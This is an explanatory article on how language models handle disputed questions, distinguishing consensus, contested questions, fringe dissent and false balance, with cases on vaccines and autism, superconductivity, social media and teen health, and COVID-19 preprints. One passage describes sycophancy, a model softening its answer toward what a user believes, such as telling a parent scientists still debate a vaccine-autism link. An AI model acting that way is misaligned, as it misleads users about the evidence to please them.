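# Can language models explain why a question is contested and tell expert consensus from fringe dissent?

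## What is a model being asked to do when a question is disputed?

A large language model is a computer program that has learned to write text by training on a very large body of it. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on these models, and people ask them all kinds of factual questions, some of which are disputed. Specialists may disagree among themselves, they may agree while part of the public disagrees with them, or two claims may only seem to conflict.

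Besides giving a verdict, a useful answer to a disputed question tells the reader whether specialists really disagree, roughly how many hold each position, and why. These are facts about researchers rather than about the subject in dispute, so a model can be right about whether vaccines cause autism and wrong about whether experts disagree on it, or the reverse. Counting experts can't, however, settle disputes over values, such as whether a state should make vaccination compulsory.

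### The task in four steps

1. Decide whether the relevant experts disagree at all. Relevant experts are people whose training and published work bear directly on the question asked, so an epidemiologist counts on vaccines but not on superconductors.
2. Estimate the expert distribution, meaning the share of relevant experts who hold each position.
3. Give the reason for disagreement: the feature of the evidence, methods, concepts or standards that keeps the experts apart.
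4. Write an answer that reflects all of this, both in its wording and in the room it gives each view.

Estimating how many experts hold each view is a separate task from noticing that they disagree. "Experts disagree" is true of a field where 55 of 100 specialists favour one answer, 30 another and 15 a third. It is also true of a field that splits 98 to 2, but there it would mislead nearly all readers.

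This section uses a few terms for the situations a model can face and the ways an answer can misdescribe them. The examples concern vaccines, city traffic and superconductors, which are materials that carry electric current without resistance.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Consensus | An answer that the great majority of relevant experts accept on the evidence | Childhood vaccines do not cause autism |
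| Contested question | A question to which substantial shares of relevant experts give incompatible answers | What makes copper-oxide ceramics superconduct at such high temperatures? |
| Minority position | A view that a small but real share of relevant experts hold and argue for from evidence | Bipolarons (electrons bound together by the distortion they cause in a crystal) explain high-temperature superconductivity |
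| Fringe dissent | A view with almost no support among relevant experts, however often or loudly people state it | Childhood vaccines cause autism |
| Apparent conflict | Two claims that look opposed but can both be true, because they concern different conditions, populations or definitions | "The bus is faster" and "driving is faster", each about a different city |
| False balance | Presenting a consensus and fringe dissent as if they had comparable support | "Scientists are divided over whether vaccines cause autism" |
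| Overstated consensus | Presenting a contested or thinly studied question as settled | "Physicists now know how high-temperature superconductors work" |

Nobody has fixed the percentage at which a substantial share becomes a minority, or a minority becomes a fringe, so borderline cases will stay arguable. But these definitions are all based on counting relevant experts rather than articles, broadcasts or posts.

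False balance often comes from journalists' wish to be fair, according to *The Table of Media Bias Elements* (Menzner and Leidner, 2026), a catalogue of 38 kinds of slanted sentence in the news. Journalists get used to presenting both sides on matters of opinion, then do the same with facts that anyone can check. One example in the catalogue is a passage that accepts that Barack Obama was born in Hawaii, then tells readers it is fine to keep questioning it. A chatbot that hedged every answer would make this mistake on every settled question, while one that always sided flatly with the majority would overstate the consensus wherever a question was really open. No single tone suits every question, because the right answer depends on the kind of dispute.

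### Three disputes that call for different answers

Researchers agree that vaccines do not cause autism. An advisory committee of the World Health Organization (WHO) reviewed the evidence several times between 2002 and 2012 and never found support for a causal link, according to WHO's *Vaccines, Thimerosal and Autism Spectrum Disorder, evidence review 2010-2025* (2025). In late 2025 the committee reviewed the evidence again, covering 31 primary studies. CIDRAP's *WHO expert panel reaffirms no link between vaccines and autism* reports that it examined whether vaccines containing the preservative thiomersal raise the risk of autism and whether vaccines in general contribute to it. The committee found no causal association.

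The dissent is still widely publicised. Seitz and Armour (2026), in *Kennedy's Quiet Hunt for Autism Culprits Stalls*, reported that President Trump publicly blamed childhood vaccines for a rise in autism in August 2026, although his health secretary's research had yet to produce evidence of a link. A poll by KFF (2026), a US health-policy research organisation, found that 66% of American adults had heard the false claim that the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine has been proven to cause autism. In a University of Pennsylvania survey of August 2026, only 13% believed in a link, while 68% called the claim false and 19% were unsure, according to IBTimes Australia's *Most Americans Reject Vaccine-Autism Link, New Poll Finds* (2026). The 66% who had heard the claim and the 13% who believed in a link are shares of the public, and a model that mistook either for a share of experts would report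 a live scientific dispute where none exists.

A health agency's web page is usually a fair guide to what specialists think, but official statements can mislead in the same way. On 19 November 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) rewrote its page on vaccines and autism. The agency had told readers that studies show no link. It now calls the claim that vaccines do not cause autism "not evidence-based", arguing that studies have not ruled out the possibility that they do. Debra Houry, who had been chief medical officer at the CDC, said that its scientists played no part in the rewrite, according to CIDRAP's *After unprecedented autism-vaccine messaging change, scientists, advocates say CDC no longer trustworthy*. Houry had resigned that August and was speaking as a critic, but researchers in the field also objected in The Transmitter's *Autism scientists push back on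 CDC’s inaccurate vaccine claims*.

Specialists disagree about how high-temperature superconductors work, though the dispute gets little public attention. In an ordinary superconductor, vibrations of the crystal bind electrons into pairs, and the pairs move without resistance. In 1986 physicists discovered copper-oxide ceramics that superconduct at temperatures too high for this account, and the field still has no broad consensus on what binds the electrons in these materials. In *Can LLMs extract scientific consensus?*, Cheng, He and colleagues (2026) used a language model to sort roughly 18,000 highly cited papers on superconductivity by the mechanism each one supports. They settled on nine candidates with help from domain experts. Crystal vibrations, magnetic fluctuations and interactions among the electrons themselves drew the most support across all the materials in the collection. Bipolarons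 drew little, which is why they serve above as the example of a minority position. The example is loose because the study counted papers rather than physicists, and Cheng and colleagues warn that thin support in the literature does not make a mechanism wrong.

The same study shows that one question can involve both apparent and real disagreement. Support for each mechanism varies with the material. The discovery of superconductivity in magnesium diboride strengthened the case for crystal vibrations, while the copper oxides drew attention to magnetic explanations. Two physicists who name different mechanisms may therefore only appear to disagree, because they are talking about different materials. But physicists do disagree about the mechanism in the copper oxides.

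*DRAGged into CONFLICTS* (Cattan, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025), a study of how models handle search results that disagree, includes the question "Is public transportation faster than driving in cities?" One page in the results said that reserved lanes might make the bus faster than driving, while another cited a study in which driving got Americans to work twice as fast. Both can be right because the answer depends on the city, so the question has no rival camps.

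Cattan and colleagues offer a simple test, which is whether one person could reasonably agree with all the sources at once. If so, the answer should merge them. If not, the right treatment depends on why the sources conflict. The answer should summarize incompatible opinions or research findings neutrally, prefer newer sources to outdated ones, and leave out false information. The test works well for spotting an apparent conflict, but it helps less with determining how expert opinion is distributed, because the scheme classifies documents rather than experts. Two conflicting pages on vaccines and autism fail the test just as two conflicting pages on superconductivity do, but a neutral summary would be appropriate only for the pages on superconductivity.

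### Getting one step right and the next one wrong

A model might correctly answer that vaccines do not cause autism, then wrongly add that the dispute continues because too few people have studied the question. Researchers have studied it for more than 25 years, according to the American College of Physicians' *Statement from Leading Medical, Health and Patient Advocacy Groups* (2025). A better explanation would mention the fraudulent 1998 paper in *The Lancet* that purported to show a link. The journal retracted it, but "the idea has never gone away", as the WHO's director-general said in the UN's *WHO / TEDROS PRESSER* (2025). With fringe dissent, then, the third step is to explain why people outside the field doubt the answer, since the experts hardly do.

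Cheng and colleagues attribute the lack of consensus about superconductivity to the nature of the knowledge, not to a shortage of data. Claims about mechanism are scattered across a vast literature, authors often make them indirectly, and new materials and techniques keep forcing revisions. Decisive measurements and calculations are also exceptionally hard in these materials, and many of the most common measurements fit several mechanisms at once. More of the same experiments probably wouldn't settle the question, though a reader told only that data were scarce would expect them to.

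Tests of real systems show similar gaps. In *Expert Evaluation of LLM World Models* (Guo, Tikhanovskaya and colleagues, 2025), specialists in superconductivity graded chatbots from late 2024 and found that many answers acknowledged several perspectives but mixed speculation with accepted consensus. Those systems could recognize a disagreement but were poor at identifying who held which position. Cattan and colleagues found a gap at the writing stage. On questions with a single correct answer, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, in its reasoning mode, included that answer about 91% of the time. Across all the questions, it handled the conflict between sources appropriately only about 68% of the time. Developers have since replaced all of these models, so the scores are weak evidence of how current ones perform. The gap between the two scores is more useful, because a test that checked only for correct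 facts would have missed it.

### How a model arrives at its answer

Developers first train a model to predict text. Their software shows it passages from an enormous collection of web pages, books and articles, has it guess each next word or piece of a word, and adjusts its internal numbers to make the actual continuation more probable. Developers filter this material, but most of it has no label showing who is a relevant expert. What the model learns about a dispute comes from how people have written about it.

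Developers then train the model further, on examples of good answers and on judgements about which of two answers is better. These judgements come from human raters or other models, often under written rules. This later training turns a predictor of text into an assistant. It also affects how firmly the assistant states things and when it offers two sides. As a result, two models that learned from much the same text can describe the same dispute quite differently.

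A system prompt is a set of instructions that a developer or company places before the user's conversation, usually hidden from the user. It changes the answers without changing the model. Guo and colleagues tested NotebookLM, a Google product that answers from documents the user supplies, with instructions that asked for a "summary of major different perspectives or points of view". The graders thought NotebookLM stood out for presenting competing views, occasionally to excess. The instructions alone don't explain this result, because NotebookLM also had 1,726 selected papers to draw on, while the ordinary chatbots had the open web.

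Supplying documents in this way is called retrieval. Software fetches texts, often by web search, and gives them to the model as it answers. Retrieval adds recent material missing from the training text and gives the reader sources to check, but it does not determine which source to believe. A search on vaccines and autism could return both the CDC's rewritten page and the WHO review that contradicts it, and the model would still have to work out that only the review reflects what specialists think.

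Sycophancy is a model's tendency to shift its answer towards what the user seems to believe. For example, one parent might ask whether vaccines cause autism, while another writes that a vaccine gave her son autism and asks whether the research backs her up. Expert opinion is the same in both cases, but a sycophantic model will give the second parent a softer answer, perhaps claiming that scientists are still debating the point. Later training can encourage this because human raters tend to prefer answers that agree with them.

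## Why do experts disagree?

*Why do experts disagree?* (Deroover, Knight and colleagues, 2022) lists ten causes of expert disagreement, drawn from a literature review and a small set of expert interviews. Only two, competence and motivation, fit the common suspicion that one of the experts is incompetent or biased. Most of the others concern the evidence, the wording of the question or the limits of what anyone can know.

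The table below groups the causes of disagreement by what would end the dispute. It omits incompetence because that is a reason to discount one of the parties, not to call the question contested.

| Reason for disagreement | Example | What would end the dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Scarce or unobtainable data | Did microbes make the spots in a Martian rock? | Laboratory study of the rock on Earth |
| Different populations or conditions | Does hormone therapy after menopause protect the heart? | One trial that compares women who start early with women who start late |
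| Different measures or definitions | Is wine good for you? | Agreement on the drink, the amount and the health outcome |
| Different analyses of the same data | Do football referees treat darker-skinned players more harshly? | Agreement on the exact question and method before anyone sees a result |
| Several theories fit the evidence | What happens when a physicist measures a quantum particle? | A test on which the theories predict different results |
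| Different standards of proof | Is a chemical dangerous enough to restrict? | Agreement on how bad each kind of mistake would be |
| A merely verbal dispute | Is Pluto a planet? | Defining the word, or doing without it |
| Interests and allegiance | Which of two psychotherapies works better? | A trial that both camps design and agree to accept |

Real disputes often have several of these causes at once.

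### When experts rely on different evidence

In 2024 NASA's Perseverance rover drilled into a Martian rock covered in small, dark-rimmed spots. Microbes can leave spots like these, but so can chemistry without life, and the sample is still on Mars. When evidence is this weak, experts' conclusions depend heavily on what they already believed. Suppose one geologist initially put the chance of life in that rock at 1% and another put it at 30%. If the spots are twice as likely with life as without it, the first should move to about 2% and the second to 46%. Evidence 1,000 times as likely with life as without it would move them to 91% and nearly 100%, largely settling the dispute.

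Experts can also disagree because their data, though plentiful, come from different groups of people. Studies of American nurses linked hormone therapy after menopause to less heart disease. In 2002 the Women's Health Initiative, a large randomised trial, found slightly more heart disease among women taking a common combination of hormones. The nurses had mostly started treatment around menopause, while the women in the trial were 63 on average, so each result could be right for the women studied. But women who choose hormones also tend to be healthier to begin with, which alone could explain why the nurses who took them had less heart disease.

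Experts can disagree about whether one thing causes another because they define the cause or the effect differently. Deroover and colleagues use wine as an example. Researchers may disagree over whether studies of alcohol in general apply to wine, which people often drink with food and in moderation. They may also mean different outcomes by "health". Wine could be good for the heart and still raise the risk of cancer, so findings that seem to conflict could both be true, but someone deciding whether to drink it would still want to know which effect is larger.

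### When experts share the evidence

Physicists who favour different interpretations of quantum mechanics accept the same experimental results. Some hold that a measurement makes one outcome real, while others hold that every outcome happens, each in its own branch of the world. These two views predict the same results for every experiment so far, so more data of the usual kind won't settle the disagreement, and physicists choose between them on grounds such as simplicity. A few rival theories change the equations slightly, and experiments can test those.

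Two experts can agree on how likely a claim is and still disagree about whether to accept it. The philosopher Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that because evidence never proves a hypothesis, a scientist who accepts one has to decide that the evidence is strong enough, and that this depends on how serious a mistake would be. In his example, a scientist would need more certainty that a drug contains no lethal dose of a poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Philosophers call the chance of such a mistake inductive risk.

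Experts who agree on the facts can still give opposite advice if they disagree about how bad each kind of mistake would be. Suppose an expert thinks a harm is real with probability *p*, and assigns a loss of *F* to a false alarm and *M* to missing a real harm. The expected loss is *pM* from staying silent and (1 − *p*)*F* from raising the alarm, so raising it is better when *p* is greater than *F*/(*F* + *M*). This threshold is 50% if the two mistakes are equally bad, 95% if a false alarm is 19 times as bad as a miss, and 20% if a miss is four times as bad as a false alarm. Two toxicologists who both put the probability at 60% would therefore give opposite advice if one used the 95% threshold and the other used the 20% threshold.

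Another philosopher, Richard Jeffrey, objected in 1956 that scientists could just report the probability and leave the decision to others. Rudner had anticipated this reply, and held that settling on a probability already means accepting a claim. In 2000 Heather Douglas extended the argument by showing how early in the research scientists make these judgements. In her example, pathologists examined the same slides of liver tissue from rats exposed to dioxin, an industrial pollutant, and counted different numbers of tumours. Someone has to decide how to classify the borderline cases, and counting them as tumours makes dioxin look more dangerous. Jeffrey's advice is still useful, since a reader can do more with "60% likely" than with "unsafe", but the 60% may already reflect somebody's view of which mistake is worse.

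Other disputes are about words. In *Verbal Disputes* (2011), the philosopher David Chalmers proposed testing for this by asking both sides to restate their disagreement without the disputed word. If they have nothing left to disagree about, the dispute was merely verbal. Without the word "planet", astronomers still agree that Pluto is round, orbits the Sun and shares its region with many other bodies. They may still disagree about which way of grouping such bodies is more useful, but not about Pluto itself.

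Differing definitions don't prove that a dispute is verbal. Biologists define "species" in several ways, and they often disagree about whether two populations are separate species. *Taxonomic disagreement about ranks in grey-area taxa* tested whether the definitions explain the disagreement by showing taxonomists three invented borderline cases. Taxonomists given the same data still disagreed moderately, but the study found no evidence that their definitions were responsible. The kind of data in the case seemed to matter more.

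### Interests and allegiance

Deroover and colleagues note that money can affect which findings experts report and how readily they admit uncertainty. Some industries have also paid to create doubt about settled findings. Allegiance is harder to spot because it need not involve financial gain. Researchers who compare psychotherapies tend to get better results for the one they practise or helped to develop. They may deliver it with more skill, or compare it with a weak version of the rival treatment.

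Having a stake in the result is a reason to check someone's work, but it doesn't show that the work is wrong. Experiments with volunteer analysts have also shown that people can disagree without having such a stake.

### Many teams, one dataset

In a many-analyst study, independent teams receive the same data and question. In *Many Analysts, One Data Set*, Silberzahn and colleagues (2018) asked 29 teams whether football referees are more likely to give red cards to players with darker skin. Twenty teams found a statistically significant tendency and nine didn't. The estimates ranged from slightly lower odds of a red card for darker-skinned players (an odds ratio of 0.89) to nearly three times the odds (2.93).

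In *Variability in the analysis of a single neuroimaging dataset by many teams* (2020), Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues gave 70 teams the same brain scans, taken while volunteers decided whether to accept gambles. The teams answered yes or no to nine hypotheses about which regions were active. On five of the nine, between 21% and 37% of teams said yes. Yet teams that gave opposite answers had often computed very similar maps of brain activity. Some of their disagreement arose only at the end, when they had to decide how strong a signal had to be to count as a yes.

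Breznau and colleagues (2022), in *Observing many researchers using the same data and hypothesis*, went furthest in trying to explain why results vary. They had 73 teams test whether immigration reduces public support for social policies. About a quarter of the teams' statistical models showed a significant drop in support, about one in six showed a significant rise, and the rest showed neither. No two teams reached the same set of numbers. Breznau and colleagues tried to catalogue every decision each team had made, but those decisions explained less than 2.6% of the variance in the results. The teams' expertise, beliefs and attitudes also explained little.

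Ecologists also reached different results from the same data. Gould and colleagues (2025), in *Same data, different analysts*, recruited 174 teams to analyze two datasets. Most teams given the first concluded that blue tit chicks grow less when they have more siblings, but their estimates ranged from a large effect to almost none. The second dataset concerned the relationship between grass cover and eucalyptus seedlings. Most of those estimates were close to zero, some positive and some negative, but a few were far from it. Unusual results did not come mainly from unusual choices of variables or from analyses that other researchers had rated poorly.

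These results are less surprising given how many choices analysts have to make. Theories rarely dictate how to analyse data, so researchers face a series of choices, each with several defensible options, according to *Consensus-based guidance for conducting and reporting multi-analyst studies*. Four choices with two options each allow 16 different analyses, and twenty allow more than a million. The choices can also interact. For example, leaving out players with few matches might change the answer only for analysts who also adjust for the league. Even a complete list of everyone's decisions might therefore predict very little about their results.

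Some of the spread may be avoidable. Kummerfeld and Jones (2023), in *One data set, many analysts*, attribute part of it to three pitfalls in how researchers analyze data. *Marital status and risk of cardiovascular disease*, an epidemiological study of the same type, reports that sociologists who re-analyzed the football experiment found that teams had read the question in four different ways. Another re-analysis found that results were more alike among analysts whose peers had more confidence in them. Habit may also matter, since the only two analysts in the epidemiological study who chose a particular statistical model worked at the same institute.

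The size of the spread is also hard to compare across studies. *Heterogeneity in effect size estimates* found only three many-analyst studies in the social sciences that reported each analyst's result in common units. Reducing each team's work to one number can also mislead, according to *Subjective evidence evaluation survey for many-analysts studies*, because some teams use methods that don't naturally produce that number and others have doubts about the data. Teams do sometimes agree. In *fNIRS reproducibility varies with data quality, analysis pipelines, and researcher experience*, a study of brain imaging with light, 38 individuals and groups analysed the same recordings, and at least 80% of them agreed on five of seven hypotheses about the participants as a group.

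Each team's results follow from its data and code, so someone with two teams' code could change one choice at a time until the results matched. But Breznau and colleagues couldn't find a general rule linking choices to results. Without one, a person or a language model that reads two conflicting papers and attributes the conflict to a difference in method is guessing. The guess may be a good one, but the answer should call it a possible reason until somebody has tested it.

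### Smartphones, social media and adolescent mental health

In *A consensus statement on potential negative impacts of smartphone and social media*, a 2025 preprint without peer review, Capraro, Globig and colleagues split the question of whether phones and social media harm teenagers into 26 claims. They took the claims from *The Anxious Generation*, a 2024 book in which the social psychologist Jonathan Haidt blames a phone-based childhood for a decline in young people's mental health.

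More than 120 researchers took part in a Delphi process, in which a panel answers repeated surveys and sees revised conclusions between rounds. In the first survey, panelists said whether each claim was probably true and what evidence existed for it. Capraro then drafted a statement on the evidence for each claim, and the panel rated the accuracy of these statements in up to three more rounds, with revisions in between.

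At the start, 150 experts gave an overall opinion on the impact of phones and social media. Two thirds said it depended on the context, 26% called it negative and 4% called it positive. Their answers on individual claims varied much more. The table gives seven of the 26 claims, and the last column shows how many of the experts with an opinion rated the final statement accurate or somewhat accurate.

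| Claim | Probably true | Probably false | Don't know | Final statement on the evidence | Rated accurate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chronic sleep loss can harm mental health | 97% | 1% | 2% | There is evidence for this | 100% |
| Adolescent mental health has declined in the US | 91% | 4% | 5% | There is evidence for this | 99% |
| Heavy use can cause sleep deprivation | 82% | 8% | 10% | It can cause some sleep problems; deprivation is unclear | 98% |
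| Heavy use can cause behavioural addiction | 72% | 14% | 14% | Preliminary correlations, almost no experiments | 92% |
| Heavy use can cause social deprivation | 63% | 16% | 21% | Even the direction probably depends on the person and setting | 97% |
| An enforced minimum age of 16 for social media would help | 56% | 18% | 26% | Too little evidence to support or challenge this | 94% |
| Adolescent mental health has declined in Nordic countries | 41% | 7% | 52% | Some evidence, in some of the countries | 98% |

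The last column is easy to misread. On a minimum age of 16, 94% of experts agreed that the evidence was insufficient, and only 56% thought the policy would probably help. A headline saying that 94% of experts agree about the policy would wrongly suggest that they support it. Capraro and colleagues point out that someone can reject a claim and still rate the statement about its evidence as accurate.

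The reasons for doubt differ from row to row. Experts hardly disagreed about the Nordic countries. Only 7% thought the claim was false, while 44% knew of no evidence either way, mostly because they were being asked about a part of the field they didn't know. A model that counted only the yes and no answers would report strong agreement and overstate the consensus.

The disagreement about addiction is partly about definition. One panellist objected that scholars don't agree that behavioural addiction exists, while another listed questionnaires that researchers have validated for measuring it. Using Chalmers's test, the panel could drop the word "addiction" and ask whether many teenagers keep using their phones heavily despite harm they want to avoid, and whether the phone causes this. Some of the disagreement would probably remain, because the panellists also disagreed about evidence. According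 to the final statement's review, no expert had supplied an experiment, but two critics replied by pointing to a randomised experiment from 2022.

Social deprivation looks more like a difference between populations. A phone might replace a sociable teenager's evenings with friends but give an isolated teenager the only friends she has. Several panellists also worried about the direction of cause and effect across the whole debate. If depressed teenagers use social media more, the apps may be causing the depression, the depression may be leading them to use the apps more, or both. The same correlation fits all three explanations, and surveying more teenagers once wouldn't distinguish between them. Studies that follow the same teenagers over time can help, as can experiments that change how much they use social media.

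Experts disagree about the age limit partly because data is missing and partly because they apply different standards of proof. Of the experts who answered, 57% knew of no evidence on whether such a limit works. Few places had tried one, although Australia began enforcing its own in December 2025, which may supply some of the missing evidence. Haidt and his colleague Zach Rausch argued that policymakers needn't wait. In *New Study Finds Most Experts Share Concerns About the Effects of Smartphones*, published in Haidt's newsletter After Babel, they applied three standards of proof to the same survey. Proof beyond reasonable doubt would require near-unanimity, which few of the causal claims about phones reached. They argued that legislators should ask only which side is probably right, and that parents can reasonably act on a suspicion of harm. This is an application of Rudner's argument. However,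 Haidt and Rausch treat restriction as the cautious choice, whereas some panellists warned that blanket limits could cut off gay or disabled teenagers who rely on social media for support. Anyone who gives that harm more weight will want stronger evidence before acting.

Capraro and colleagues write that a majority judged 23 of the claims probably true, and Haidt and Rausch repeat the figure. The detailed results show that more than half did so for only 21. "Probably true" was the most common answer for 23, which may be what Capraro and colleagues meant.

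A more serious question is who answered. Capraro and colleagues acknowledge that several prominent sceptics are missing from the list of authors, although all received invitations and some may have replied anonymously. Experts who left after the second survey had rated the draft statements 3.55 out of 5 on average, compared with 4.42 for those who stayed. Of the anonymous respondents, 54% thought the claim about the age limit was probably false, compared with 13% of named respondents, though the anonymous group was tiny. The psychologist Ruben Arslan, who is not a specialist in the field, thinks the exercise was premature. In *Consensus* (2025), he reports that at least two researchers stayed away or dropped out because they didn't trust the process.

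Arslan also found problems in how the experts described the evidence. In more than 70 responses, experts ticked both "no evidence" and some kind of evidence for the same claim, which the survey allowed. Several experts reported repeated field studies showing that social media makes girls compare their looks more, but Arslan found no field study in the statement's own review of that claim. Experts may be right about a claim but wrong about the evidence for it, so their stated reasons need checking too.

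People on this panel have interests and allegiances, which don't all favour the same side. Haidt and Rausch helped word the claims but didn't analyse the data. The survey asked about harms and not benefits. Two authors had worked for the state of New Mexico in a case related to Meta, which owns Instagram. Another had advised Snap, which makes Snapchat, during litigation.

Experts still disagree about whether social media changes adolescents' health across the population. A 2024 report from the US National Academies concluded that published research did not support the claim that it does. Haidt and Rausch (2026), in *Social Media Is Harming Young People*, argue that it does. Both sides have also misjudged how many experts agree with them. Haidt and Rausch quote four researchers who wrote in 2024 that most scholars had reached a consensus that concerns about general social media use weren't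 warranted. The first survey is hard to reconcile with that claim, even allowing for the missing sceptics. But it doesn't establish the opposite consensus either, and Capraro and colleagues concede that nobody knows how closely their panel matches the field. Another version of their paper, titled *A collective review on some potential negative impacts*, is no longer presented as a consensus statement.

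## What separates a genuine dispute from a vocal minority?

Most people who ask about a disputed matter can't evaluate the evidence themselves, but they can often judge how credible the experts are. *Experts* (Goldman, 2001) lists five things a novice can consider when two experts contradict each other: their arguments, how many other experts side with each, their credentials and standing, their interests, and how often they have been right before. *Democracy, Public Policy, and Lay Assessments of Scientific Testimony* (Anderson, 2011) adds whether they answer their critics. Anderson thinks anyone with a high-school education and access to the web can make these checks. A language model with a search tool can make them faster, though it can misinterpret what it finds, just as a person can.

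### Checking the experts

Anderson ranks expertise on eight levels. Laypeople are at the bottom, followed by science graduates and then scientists from other fields, so a Nobel laureate in physics who comments on vaccines is only on the third level. The top three levels are active researchers in the field, researchers whose findings others build on, and the field's leaders, and the weight of a person's opinion rises steeply across them. The ranking's weakness is that people reach the top through citations, prizes and elections, which all depend on their colleagues' approval, so if a whole field shares a mistake, its leaders probably share it too.

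Experts' interests are among the easier things to look up. Goldman cites a 1999 study of research on new cancer drugs that found that 38% of the studies funded by non-profit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies. Bias could explain the difference, but it could also be that companies fund studies of drugs they already expect to do well.

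Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence of all, but a novice needs some way to tell whether an expert was right. He answers that some claims become easy to check later. Hardly anyone today could verify a forecast of a solar eclipse over Santa Fe in 2130, but anyone in the city could check it on the day by looking up. Few scientific claims are that easy to check, though some come close. For example, manufacturers had removed the preservative thiomersal from almost all routine childhood vaccines in the United States by 2001. People who blamed it for the rise in autism should have expected diagnoses to fall afterwards, but diagnoses kept rising.

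Anderson checks whether someone answers criticism by looking only at the form of the exchange. In her example, a person who rejects evolution claims that no fossils show one species turning into another. A palaeontologist lists a series leading from a four-legged land animal to modern whales, and the person repeats the claim. Someone who knows no biology can see that this isn't an answer. But the test is easy to pass. Anderson concedes that "those fossils are reptiles" would have the form of a rational reply despite being false, and a language model can now write hundreds of such replies. Goldman has a similar worry about debates, where quick, smooth answers may come from mastery of the subject or from good coaching.

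### Why independence matters

Counting the experts on each side can mislead badly if the experts got their opinions from one another. Goldman shows this with Bayes's rule, a formula for revising a belief based on evidence.

Suppose an expert would endorse a claim 60% of the time if it were true and 20% of the time if it were false. Her endorsement triples the odds that the claim is true, because 60% is three times 20%. If five such experts endorse the claim independently, the odds are multiplied by 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 3, or 243. Odds that started at 1 to 100 are then 243 to 100, a probability of about 71%. If the other four experts merely repeat the first, the odds are only 3 to 100, a probability of about 3%.

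The general rule for two experts is:

(X's endorsement if the claim is true ÷ X's endorsement if it is false) × (Y's endorsement if X endorses it and it is true ÷ Y's endorsement if X endorses it and it is false)

Each entry is a probability. If Y copies X every time, both probabilities in the second bracket are 1, so the bracket equals 1 and Y adds nothing. Y also adds nothing if he repeats X's view only 40% of the time, as long as he is equally likely to repeat it whether it is true or false.

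Experts can be partly independent. Suppose four colleagues check the first expert's work for errors, and each would endorse the claim 90% of the time if it were true and 60% if it were false. Each of their endorsements multiplies the odds by 1.5. Combined with the first expert's factor of 3, that multiplies the odds by about 15, which is far more than the 3 we would get if the colleagues had only repeated the first expert, but far less than the 243 we would get from five fully independent experts.

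A small group can therefore outweigh a large one. On these figures, two researchers who worked separately provide stronger evidence than a leader with nine devoted followers. Goldman wouldn't advise a novice to side with creationists even if they outnumbered evolutionary biologists, partly because he thinks creationists depend more on a few leaders for their views.

Coady, in *When experts disagree*, objects that the principle behind this argument isn't true in general. It could fail, for example, when followers choose their leader well. If a hundred surgeons would send their families to the same colleague, their trust is evidence that she is good, even though none of them has examined her patient. Copied opinions add little evidence when people copy for convenience or out of loyalty, but they add more when people have good reasons for choosing whom to copy.

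Miller (2013), in *When is consensus knowledge based?*, has a different complaint. Large research groups divide up the work and rely on one another's results, which makes their views highly dependent, yet they often get better answers than people working alone. He proposes asking what best explains the agreement. Knowledge is the likely explanation when three conditions hold, each to a high degree:

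- The experts share standards of evidence and mean the same thing by their terms.
- Several different lines of evidence seem to point to the same answer.
- The experts come from varied social backgrounds, so that a shared bias is unlikely to explain why they agree.

Miller illustrates the first condition with a 1994 UN population conference in Cairo. According to one analysis he cites, delegates agreed on phrases such as "women's empowerment" partly because each could interpret them differently. The second condition matters because a varied group can still be wrong. The philosopher Miriam Solomon argues that different biases sometimes push different groups of scientists towards the same theory, even though a rival theory has successes of its own. Miller accepts that this can happen, so he doesn't think a variety of people is enough without varied evidence.

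In *The Value of Independence between Experts*, Wright (2024) distinguishes two kinds of independence, making up one's own mind and having a different perspective, and values both. Five economists who never speak to each other can still make the same mistake if they all learned it from the same textbook. Reading their papers separately wouldn't reveal the shared source, because they wouldn't cite each other.

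### How loud was dissent about COVID-19?

Efstratiou, Efstratiou and colleagues (2024), in *Here's Your Evidence*, measured how far the volume of a dissenting view can exceed its support in the research. They collected about 25,000 COVID-19 preprints (papers posted before peer review) and 1.24 million tweets that mentioned them.

To estimate scientific opinion, the researchers randomly sampled 200 preprints on each of four topics. Two team members read the abstracts and judged whether each supported or opposed official guidance, leaving out unclear ones. To estimate opinion on Twitter, the researchers labelled 200 users by hand and trained a program to classify all 346,000 based on who retweeted whom. About 29% of the users opposed the guidance.

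| Topic | Preprints against guidance | Tweets from users against guidance | Ratio | Share against guidance among the 20 most-tweeted preprints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccines | 4.2% | 45.4% | 10.8 | 50.0% |
| Masks, lockdowns and other measures | 6.5% | 21.7% | 3.3 | 31.3% |
| Dangers of the disease | 5.8% | 29.6% | 5.1 | 27.8% |
| Drug treatments | 23.8% | 51.3% | 2.2 | 68.4% |

The tweets made scientists look almost evenly split over the vaccines. Much of the distortion came from a few popular papers. The 20 most-tweeted preprints on each topic received between a third and nearly three quarters of all mentions. Preprints against the guidance had a median of 193 mentions, compared with 28 for the others. Preprints covered in the news also tended to get more tweets, but there was no clear link between tweets and citations by other researchers.

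The ratio of nearly 11 for vaccines is less precise than it looks, because the 4.2% is only six or seven papers once unclear abstracts are excluded. With 12 such papers, the ratio would have been about six. The study also counted papers rather than scientists, and classified tweets by who posted them rather than by what they said. Some of the drug preprints classed as "against guidance" only urged caution about a treatment. None of these problems could plausibly explain the whole gap on vaccines, and the pattern remained when Efstratiou and colleagues looked only at preprints that later passed peer review.

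Many opponents of the guidance weren't independent voices either. More opponents joined Twitter on 25–27 April 2022 than in any other three-day period, and these new accounts almost exclusively amplified people who were already prominent. Efstratiou and colleagues call the spike suspicious, though it may have an innocent explanation, since Twitter accepted Elon Musk's offer to buy the company on 25 April. Either way, in Goldman's terms, the new accounts added almost nothing to the case against the guidance.

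### Manufactured doubt

Some vocal minorities grow with paid help. In *Merchants of Doubt* (2010), the historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway describe how American tobacco companies hired a public relations firm in 1953, as evidence mounted that smoking caused lung cancer. The companies funded research and publicised any scientist who questioned the link. "Doubt is our product," a tobacco executive wrote in a 1969 memo. Smokers who thought the question was open had a reason to keep smoking, so the companies didn't have to prove that cigarettes were safe.

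Oreskes and Conway found the same methods, and some of the same people, in later disputes over acid rain, the ozone hole and climate change. Frederick Seitz, a solid-state physicist and former president of the US National Academy of Sciences, helped a tobacco company distribute research money and later cast doubt on global warming. He was distinguished in his own field, but on Anderson's ranking he was an outsider on both smoking and climate.

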